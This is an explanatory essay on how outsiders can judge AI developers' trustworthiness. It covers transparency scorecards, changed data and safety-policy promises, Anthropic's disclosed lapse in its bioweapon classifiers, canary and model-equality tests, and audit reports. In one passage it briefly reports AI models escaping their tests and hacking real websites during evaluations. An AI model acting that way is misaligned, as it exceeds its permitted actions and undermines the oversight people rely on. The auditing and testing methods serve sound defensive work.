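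*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed many of the indicators between the two editions, which probably explains some of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

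One item in the index scores developers on whether they disclose which of their products supply usage data for training. Anthropic scored zero. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which gives the index's reasons for each score, the company had said that it trained on data from Claude users who opted in, but had not made clear which products this covered. It earned the point for the next item, which covers telling users how their data is used and how to opt out.

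The index also illustrates the problem of trusting a company on one subject because it has a good reputation on another. Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, and several that OpenAI didn't. One of the two it missed covered disclosure of its data retention and deletion policy. A hospital that cared most about this policy and chose Anthropic for its overall openness would have picked the company that disclosed less about it. Neither result shows whether either company actually deletes data.

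Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all landed in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but had met only 53 percent of Wang and colleagues' indicators and none of those on weight security.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the most recent of the three scorecards, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One of the 37 indicators is user privacy. Two others are whether a company engaged with the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement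 on superintelligence, so its grade depends partly on whether it shares the institute's outlook. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: share of White House indicators met | Wan and colleagues: change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, July 2026 |
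|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the last column) | 77% | −6 | C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | −2 | No grade |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | −37 | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do better than Meta in every column, so their better reputations have some basis. But all three scorecards rely largely on what companies publish or say in survey responses. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic disclosed a serious failure in its biological-weapons safeguards.

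### Promises about data that changed

In June 2024 Anthropic said that it had not yet trained its generative models on "any customer or user-submitted data" and would not do so "unless a user gives us explicit permission" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The first part of this statement was out of date by the following year, when the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed data from users who had opted in among the sources of training data.

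In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked people with personal accounts to decide whether it could train on their chats. Someone who clicked through the notice without reading it could have allowed this. By July 2026 Anthropic was telling customers that they "can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings".

None of this proves that the 2024 statement was false. It described the past and gave a rule with an exception, which the company later used much more. But a reputation can last after the terms it was based on have changed. A doctor who heard in 2024 that Anthropic doesn't train on users' chats, for example, may still be repeating it.

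The system card is also relevant to the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzymes. It reports that Anthropic trained two versions of Claude on users' data, while the company's terms show only that it was allowed to.

Other developers have changed their data policies too, sometimes in the customer's favour. Until March 2023, OpenAI could use data that businesses sent through its API to improve its models unless they opted out. It then switched to the current default, under which businesses must opt in. A business that still judged OpenAI by its earlier practice would have trusted it too little. In both cases, the current terms are better evidence than the company's history.

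### Safety frameworks that changed

Developers have also rewritten their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to assess severe risks and decide when a model needs more safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

Some of the revisions are minor, but even these show that a company controls the wording of its own promises. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic's explanation that a short deadline leads to rushed and worse tests is plausible, and few companies would have mentioned a three-day delay. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, whom it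 had previously covered.

The largest change to the policy came in February 2026, with version 3.0. An earlier version had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", on what Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 relies more on a public list of goals and regular risk reports. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic describes the goals as "no hard commitments" and says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on Anthropic's concern for its reputation, where they might have relied on a firm rule. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which is a much weaker assurance than a duty to pause.

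Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to keep what worked and make its decisions more transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw the rewrite as a sign that Anthropic was "open for business" and dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Khlaaf also argued that the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now.

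Khlaaf's account of the motive is hard to test, but Mowshowitz's complaint is fair. A promise to pause is valuable only if it holds when pausing becomes expensive, and people chose employers and policies partly on the expectation that it would. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change and publishing a list of its revisions. The new risk reports have also been more revealing than many people expected.

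The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. All four once banned military uses of their models and later sought defence work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

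The inequality helps explain why so many companies retreated from the same promise. A pause at the frontier could cost a developer billions of dollars while its competitors carried on, so g is enormous. If dropping the pledge saves $5 billion and costs $2 billion in lost trust, the company gains by dropping it even when p is 100 percent and everyone finds out at once. Reputation can enforce cheap promises fairly well, but a promise to pause is among the most expensive a developer can make.

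Definitions matter as much for safety claims as they do for data. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company says the new wording tracks the danger better, and it may be right. But a customer who knew only that Anthropic's models were below the threshold could easily have missed that the threshold had changed.

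### The contractor chats

In its risk report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on some traffic for about eleven months. The traffic came from platforms where contractors talk with the company's models and rate their answers. Between May 2025 and April 2026, around 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

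The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic said many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated people with bad intentions. It added that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

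An outsider who tested Claude through the public service during those months would not have found this fault, because it affected a different route. It also seems to have been unintentional. Anthropic gained nothing obvious from leaving contractors unfiltered, so g was roughly zero and the inequality held easily. The failure still happened, even though Anthropic had the best overall grade in the July index.

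Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed on the platforms in the period. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to get past the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, and for the rest of the 133 million exchanges Anthropic is relying on its own model.

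The disclosure also corrected an earlier report. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic had assessed the risk as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. In August it changed the February assessment to "low". The February report was honest and detailed, but mistaken. Outside review didn't necessarily help. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, but that section dealt with AI that automates research, not with biological weapons.

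The contractor platforms had a second problem. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which is a good response time. The outside tip is also an example of the pooling of information working.

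In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic for revealing embarrassing failures it could have kept to itself, provided it hadn't left out the worst. There is some reason to wonder whether it had. Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents to review the draft. The model called the draft largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic published the objection and called the model's criticisms fair, but kept the incident redacted.

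Concern for reputation can discourage developers from admitting mistakes. Suppose admitting a mistake it found itself would cost a developer $30 million in lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $2 billion. If the chance of being caught is 1 percent, hiding the mistake has an expected cost of $20 million and is the cheaper choice. Customers who punish every admission therefore make developers less likely to admit later mistakes. A company that discloses anyway either thinks it is more likely than that to be caught or cares about more than money.

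Other developers may have similar gaps. OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that some of its models had escaped their tests. According to Mowshowitz, events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents in which its models hacked real websites during evaluations. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguards. A customer can't tell whether the others have fewer failures, haven't looked for them, or have looked and kept quiet.

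US congressman Greg Casar pressed Anthropic about the three incidents. His office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered whether they were the only ones among the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. Anthropic's own risk report gives a reason to keep asking, since it says the contractor failure makes it more likely that similar problems exist without the company knowing.

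## Testing a closed service from outside

Casar had to ask Anthropic because only Anthropic can search its own records. But customers can run some tests themselves with an ordinary account. A hospital, for example, can look for signs that a developer trained on its notes, or check whether a reseller runs the model it advertises. These tests are better at showing that a company broke a promise than that it kept one, and none can show that a deleted note is gone from the developer's backups.

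### Planting a canary

Suppose a hospital wants to test the promise that the developer doesn't train on its business account. It could plant a canary as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings in the same format, such as nine-digit reference numbers, and choose one by lottery.
2. Put the chosen string into invented patient notes and paste them into the chatbot. Keep all 1,000 strings out of every other system.
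3. Wait until the developer releases a model that it trained after that date.
4. Give the new model the opening words of an invented note, measure the probability it assigns to each of the 1,000 strings as the continuation, and rank them.

If the developer never trained on the notes, the model had no way to learn which string won the lottery. The planted string is then as likely to land in any one place as in any other, so it comes first by luck once in 1,000 times. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give the general rule. If there are N candidates and the tester counts any rank from 1 to k as a hit, then

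chance of a false alarm ≤ k / N

A tester who counts a place in the top ten out of 1,000 as a positive result would therefore raise a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time. The tester doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, because the randomness comes from the hospital's own lottery.

The rule fails if the string can reach the model by another route. If a nurse copied the reference number onto a public web page, the model could have learned it there. The hospital also has to count its attempts, because repeating the test on 20 new models raises the chance of at least one lucky first place to about 2 percent.

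Researchers often report the result as "exposure", a measure from *The Secret Sharer* (2018). It equals log₂(N) − log₂(rank), where N is the number of candidates, so the top-ranked string out of 1,000 scores about 10. Jagielski (2023) explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a string the model hasn't memorised will on average rank near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1.

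Several canaries can together provide strong evidence even if none ranks first. Suppose the hospital plants 20 strings, each drawn from its own list of 1,000. Three or more would reach the top ten of their lists by luck only about once in 1,000 times, so that result is about as convincing as a first-place rank when only one string is planted.

### Why a null result proves little

If the planted string ranks 480th, the developer may have kept its promise, or it may have trained on the notes without leaving a trace the test can detect.

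Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid artificial passages in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Short and medium-length passages were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. When 100-token passages were repeated 1,000 times, the test rated a planted passage as more likely to be in the training data than an unplanted one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger models usually memorise more, but a hospital that pasted a note into a service once shouldn't expect to be able to detect it later.

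*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) compares matching models trained with and without inserted texts. It found that models memorise a password better when it appears once in a small training set than once in a large one. Models can also forget a text that doesn't recur later in training.

Planting more copies of a canary may not help, because developers commonly remove duplicates before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes varying the copies slightly so that they survive deduplication, but acknowledges that a determined developer could still remove them. Adding canaries can also dramatically increase memorisation, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), so a test with hundreds of them may be a poor guide to whether a model would memorise one real note.

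A developer could also pass the test while breaking its promise. If it removed the reference numbers and trained on the rest of each note, the training data would still contain the clinical details but not the canary. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a developer trains on rewritten versions of a text and the model memorises the new wording instead of the original.

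Finally, the service may not return token probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API could return them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step and Anthropic's returned none, according to a survey of services in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Without probabilities, the tester can give the model the first half of each string and count how often it produces the second half. This version of the test will miss weak memorisation, but the 1-in-1,000 calculation still holds if the tester fixes the scoring method in advance and doesn't settle ties in the planted string's favour.

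### Planting a habit

Text canaries, or planted strings, work especially badly for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards answers that people or programs rate highly. This stage changes a model's habits more than its knowledge. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) simulated it on small models at Google and found that text canaries scored 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

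The researchers then tried to teach the chatbot an unusual response that they could later test for. The tester uploads documents containing a rare marker, gets the chatbot to add something odd to its answers, such as a run of emoji, and rates those answers highly. If the developer trains on the documents along with the ratings, the next model should be slightly more likely to give the odd response when the marker appears. The researchers trained 100 models for each of two tasks, half of them on the documents. With the threshold set to wrongly flag about 10 percent of the models not trained on the documents, the test correctly flagged 67 percent of those that were on one task and 60 percent on the other.

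A 10 percent false-alarm rate is too high for a public accusation. If one developer in 20 were cheating, about three quarters of the accusations would be false. Canaries made up 1 percent of the training examples, and the signal disappeared when they made up less than 0.1 percent. Chen and colleagues think a determined tester could get canaries to 1 percent of the examples, because reinforcement learning may use only tens or hundreds of thousands of conversations. But they take those figures from papers published in 2022 and 2024, and developers may use far more conversations now.

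When one of Claude's business customers clicks a feedback button, it gives Anthropic permission to train on the conversation, so a hospital that rated answers this way would be authorising the training it wanted to detect. The method is better suited to testing a narrower claim, such as Anthropic's statement that it excludes raw documents fetched from a connected service even when it trains on the chat.

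### Guessing about notes already sent

Most hospitals will think of canaries only after they have sent thousands of real notes. They might then turn to membership inference, guessing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest way is to measure the probability the model assigns to the text and guess "yes" if that probability is unusually high.

It is hard to decide what counts as unusual, because a model can predict a routine discharge letter even if it was never trained on it. To measure how often the method raises false alarms, the hospital would need to know how the same model would behave if the developer had trained it without the letter. Zhang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't find this out, because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to train another large model.

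Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing the suspect text with texts written after the model's training ended. But newer texts mention newer events, so the model may assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but it only works for texts from around that date, and developers' stated cutoffs aren't always accurate.

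Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every line of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because reviews and fan pages across the web use that name. A membership test on the Copenhagen biologists' drafts could go wrong in the same way, since other papers about the same enzymes might raise the probability a model assigns to their sentences.

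Membership inference is often inaccurate as well. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known methods on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings it scored below 70 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50 percent.

One stronger kind of evidence that a model was trained on old notes is word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage in response to a short prompt. Coincidence is a very poor explanation, because so many other continuations were possible. Zhang and colleagues accept such reproduction as sound proof of training.

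The other kind comes from random strings that the notes already contain. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses strings such as shortened web links and file hashes (fingerprints that a program computes from a file). An auditor can generate thousands of fresh strings in the same format and rank the real one among them, as with a planted canary. On open models with known training data, the method identified the datasets the developers had used, without false alarms. A hospital could try this if its records system stamps a random identifier on each note and the identifier appears nowhere else. The hospital would face the same problems of weak memorisation and hidden probabilities.

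### Checking which model is running

A company that hosts somebody else's model can save money by quantising it (storing the weights less precisely) or by substituting a smaller model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect either change from the answers alone.

The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a reference copy, such as an open model running on the tester's own computer. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two identical copies will give different answers. The tester therefore compares the two collections as a whole. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character, and then calculates

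difference = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

If both groups come from the same model, answers match about as well between the groups as within them, and the difference is close to zero. To check whether a larger difference could be luck, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. If only 1 percent of the shuffles give a difference as large as the original, luck is an unlikely explanation.

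In simulations with about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77 percent of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses from which a company serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and some companies' versions differed from Meta's as much as a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider knew of the work before publication.

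The test shows that two services differ but not why. The cause could be quantisation, a hidden watermark or a mistake in the settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and usually don't document them. So a failed test justifies asking the provider for an explanation, but not accusing it of fraud.

A dishonest provider can also evade the test. Cai and colleagues found that if a provider used a quantised model for only a fifth of its answers, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, the test usually missed quantisation even when it affected every answer. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the chatbot what model it is doesn't solve this, because the provider can add a hidden instruction telling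 it to give a different name.

With a closed model, the tester has no weights to use as a reference, so *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a reseller with an endpoint the tester already trusts. A hospital could compare Claude on Amazon's cloud with Claude bought directly from Anthropic. But if Anthropic had quietly served a cheaper model through both, the two would match. Proving which model the developer itself runs would require cryptography or secure hardware, and the developer's cooperation.

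Checks on resellers are still worthwhile. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A clinic that bought cheap access this way could be getting dangerously bad answers while believing it was using a well-known model. A reseller that passes a check could still switch models later.

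A customer can also compare a service with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent short prompts to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. In laboratory tests, sending just the letter "x" was enough to detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

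This kind of monitoring can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or an edited hidden instruction. It also works only where the service returns probabilities, as 23 percent of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large gateway to other companies' models. A hospital that tested a chatbot for dosing errors in March would still find it useful to know that something changed in April, because it could repeat the test.

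### How much access an audit needs

All these are black-box tests, in which the tester sees only what goes into the service and what comes out. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more access than this. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which inputs are likely to break a safeguard, study the model's internal workings, and train it further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it normally doesn't show.

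If a tester checks a safety claim by sending 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 requests chosen the same way would succeed. But that figure doesn't cover real attackers, who keep adjusting the requests that nearly work rather than choosing them at random.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that such tests work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves, and carry less risk than handing over the weights. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. It is harder to determine which claims need more access, and how much.

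Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a little more access can help a lot. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the finished chatbot kept only 17 to 23 percent of the preference planted in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, so an auditor who could query the reward model would have a much stronger signal to look for. Chauvin and colleagues made monitoring about a thousand times cheaper by using the model's output probabilities instead of its text. *RepoMark* (2025), a ranking test for programmers who suspect that a developer trained on their code, also needs the model's output scores. The paper suggests that for a closed model, a third party such as a court could act as the auditor.

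A developer could therefore make outside tests much more powerful by returning the probability of any string a customer submits, without giving anyone the weights. Developers have reason to hesitate, because researchers have used detailed probabilities to work out confidential facts about a model's design. According to Cai and colleagues, several providers restricted such features afterwards. Giving fuller access only to approved auditors seems a reasonable compromise.

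Even then, outside testers would not be able to detect some failures, such as the missing biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Discovering their absence would have required access closer to an employee's.

### Permission to test

Pasting invented notes into a chatbot looks like ordinary use, but testing safeguards means sending the kinds of request that the usage rules forbid. The developer may respond by closing the account or threatening legal action, and a hospital that runs these tests could lose a tool its staff use every day.

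*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that developers make two voluntary promises to researchers who test in good faith and in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would protect researchers from legal action if they followed established practices for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts because of the research.

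The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. The condition makes sense because a company embarrassed by a finding has a motive to call the researcher malicious. But somebody has to decide, since a person looking for help with a weapon could claim to be doing research. An independent body that approved projects in advance might be fairer to both sides.

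A safe harbour would protect testers but would not give them more access to the system. The service might still return no probabilities, for example. The safe harbour would also be another promise from the developer, so a tester should get the current terms in writing and check that they cover both legal action and account closure.

Asking for permission can also spoil a test, because a developer that knows which account belongs to the tester could treat it differently. A hospital would do better to plant its canaries unannounced in its normal workspace, after checking that its contract allows this. For attacks on safeguards, it should get permission and use a separate account, though the results may then be less representative of the service its doctors use.

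## Reading certificates and audit reports on data handling

A hospital that asks an AI vendor how it protects patients' notes will usually get documents rather than access to its systems. Anthropic, for example, puts its audit documents in an online Trust Center. Vendors usually provide a SOC 2 report and one or two ISO certificates, and some now add a newer certificate called AIUC-1. These are often the best evidence a customer can get about a vendor's internal practices, because an outsider has examined private records. But each document covers only certain products, dates and criteria, and a promise not to train on customers' data can easily fall outside all of them.

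### How to read a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 (short for System and Organization Controls 2) is an examination of a service company's controls, which are routine safeguards such as a rule that a manager must approve anyone who wants to open the chat logs. Certified public accountants do the examination and issue the report under standards from their American professional body, the AICPA, according to its *System and Organization Controls*. The vendor will usually ask a customer to sign a confidentiality agreement before handing over the full report, and it is worth signing because a customer can learn almost nothing from a SOC 2 logo on a website.

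The first things to check in an audit report are its type and dates. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. A vendor that installed a deletion program on March 31 could get a clean Type I report for that day even if the program crashed in April. An auditor doing a Type II examination covering April to September would have a good chance of catching the crash if they tested deletion. Vendors often fill the gap between reports with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The vendor writes this letter itself, so it is not independent evidence.

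EY lists five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report may cover one or more of them, as BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide* notes, though in practice every report includes security. A hospital would want a report that covers both confidentiality and privacy. Confidentiality covers how the company protects and disposes of information it has agreed to keep confidential. Privacy covers how it collects, uses, keeps, shares and disposes of personal information.

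The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" under each criterion, which are examples of what good controls might address. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls do not have to address every one. So a customer who finds a point about data use in the AICPA's guidance still has to look for a matching test in the vendor's report.

The vendor's management writes the system description, which names the products, servers, staff and data that the examination covers. It also sets out the main promises the vendor makes to customers, and the auditor judges the controls against those promises. If management leaves out the promise not to train on customers' data, the auditor has little reason to check whether the vendor keeps it.

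In a SOC 2 report, subcontractors are called "subservice organisations". The vendor can include a subcontractor's controls in the examination or carve them out. If it carves them out, the auditor examines how the vendor supervises the subcontractor but not what the subcontractor does. Most vendors carve out their cloud hosts, which is reasonable because the big hosts have their own SOC 2 reports.

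The report also lists duties left to the customer, called "complementary user entity controls". These might include closing the accounts of staff who leave or switching off feedback buttons that share conversations. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* lists both subcontractors and customers' duties among the parts of a report now under scrutiny. A hospital that neglects its duties can lose the protection the report describes even if the vendor keeps its promises.

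The auditor's opinion is near the front of an audit report. An unqualified opinion is clean, a qualified opinion is clean except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means the problems are too serious and widespread for a qualified one. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, usually for lack of evidence. Later in the report, a long table lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. A failed test is called an exception, and an auditor can list several exceptions and still give a clean opinion if they seem minor overall. Customers should still read the exceptions, because an auditor might reasonably treat a late deletion as minor for the average customer when a hospital may consider it serious.

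The criteria may soon become more useful for this purpose. In late October 2026 the AICPA proposed the first substantive rewrite since it introduced the current version in 2017. The draft adds a criterion on data disposal and adds AI risks to much of the guidance, according to Fitzgerald (2026) of Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it adopts the new criteria, they will apply to examinations beginning on or after December 31, 2027, so hospitals will be reading reports based on the old criteria for at least another year.

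### An invented report on "no training on customer data"

Suppose a hospital is considering an imaginary developer called Larkspur, whose SOC 2 report contains the following.

| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type and period | Type II, January 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| System | The Larkspur API and the servers that run it |
| Criteria | Security and availability |
| Promise to customers | "Larkspur does not train its models on customer data" |
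| Subcontractor | Brightmark, which reviews flagged chats (carved out) |
| Control 14 | A manager approves every request for access to the chat logs |
| Test of control 14 | The auditor examined 25 of 310 requests and found an approval for each |
| Exception | One former employee's account stayed open for nine days |
| Opinion | Unqualified |

Larkspur or its subcontractor could be training on patients' notes even if everything in the report is true. A busy manager who reads the promise, the test and the opinion could still conclude that an accountant has confirmed that Larkspur doesn't train on them.

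The hospital's doctors may use Larkspur Clinic, a note-taking app that Larkspur launched in February, instead of the API. The app stores its logs separately and is outside the audit's scope, so the auditor never looked at where those logs go.

Larkspur also left out the privacy criteria. Control 14 is a security control, meant to keep unauthorised people out of the logs. If an engineer got a manager's approval and then copied the logs into the training data, control 14 would still have worked as designed. If Larkspur had included the privacy criteria, the auditor would have had to consider whether the company uses personal information only for its stated purposes, which is much closer to the hospital's question. The privacy criteria might not cover a note after Larkspur had removed the patient's name, so the hospital should want the confidentiality criteria as well.

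Finally, Brightmark receives copies of flagged chats and might keep them or use them to train its own misuse detector. The auditor excluded Brightmark's controls from the examination, so the hospital should ask for Brightmark's own SOC 2 report and check that it covers the same months and the service that Larkspur buys.

Fixing the scope would still leave some doubt, because auditors usually test samples. If managers had never approved 10 of the 310 requests, a random sample of 25 would miss all 10 about 43 percent of the time. With only one unapproved request, the sample would miss it 92 percent of the time. Sampling is a sensible way to find a control that fails often, but a developer could train on the logs after copying them just once. A SOC 2 auditor therefore offers "reasonable assurance" about controls and does not certify that a particular event never happened.

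The hospital could ask for a more specific review, known as "agreed-upon procedures," in which accountants carry out a list of checks and report what they found without giving an overall opinion. They could check whether any route leads from the hospital's notes to Larkspur's training data, though they would depend on Larkspur to reveal every route. Larkspur would probably refuse such a request from one small clinic unless the contract required it, but several large customers asking together would have a better chance.

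### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO certificate is usually only a page or two. It names the company, the standard, the scope and the expiry date, but doesn't include the detailed tests found in a SOC 2 report. To earn one, a company shows an outside certification body that it runs a management system, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks that it regularly reviews and improves. Certificates normally last three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year.

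ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. A certified company assesses its own risks and decides which controls from the standard's list it needs. The current list includes deleting information that the company no longer needs. The company's Statement of Applicability records which controls it adopted and why it excluded the others. A hospital should ask for this statement, since two companies with identical certificates may have adopted quite different controls.

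ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the development and use of AI. ANAB, an American organisation that approves certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard only in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm. The standard's controls include assessing an AI system's effects on people and recording where its data came from. A company could meet these controls and still train on customers' chats, provided it had assessed the risks and kept the records.

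In a document dated August 28, 2025, Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as "independent validation" of its risk frameworks. That same month, it began asking personal users for permission to train on their chats. The standard doesn't forbid such a change, and a management system is roughly meant to help a company handle one in an orderly way. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic has people and procedures for making decisions about AI, but a customer can't use it to predict what Anthropic will decide about chats.

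### Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1

AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a standard for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks and not just answer questions. According to Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, the standard covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and prevention of errors. Unlike the ISO certificates, it involves testing the product. For example, KPMG (2026) put a product called aIQ Capture through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for false answers and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

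In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including quarterly technical retests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step. Desai has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Fieldguide, but the pairing does make sense. A SOC 2 auditor can look inside the company but may never talk to its chatbot, and so might easily miss that a carefully worded message makes an agent reveal another patient's appointment. An AIUC-1 tester can check for this.

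Quarterly retesting is useful because models change quickly. Without it, a vendor could pass an annual test in January, replace its model in February, and leave the new model untested for eleven months. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so buyers should ask which version the vendor met.

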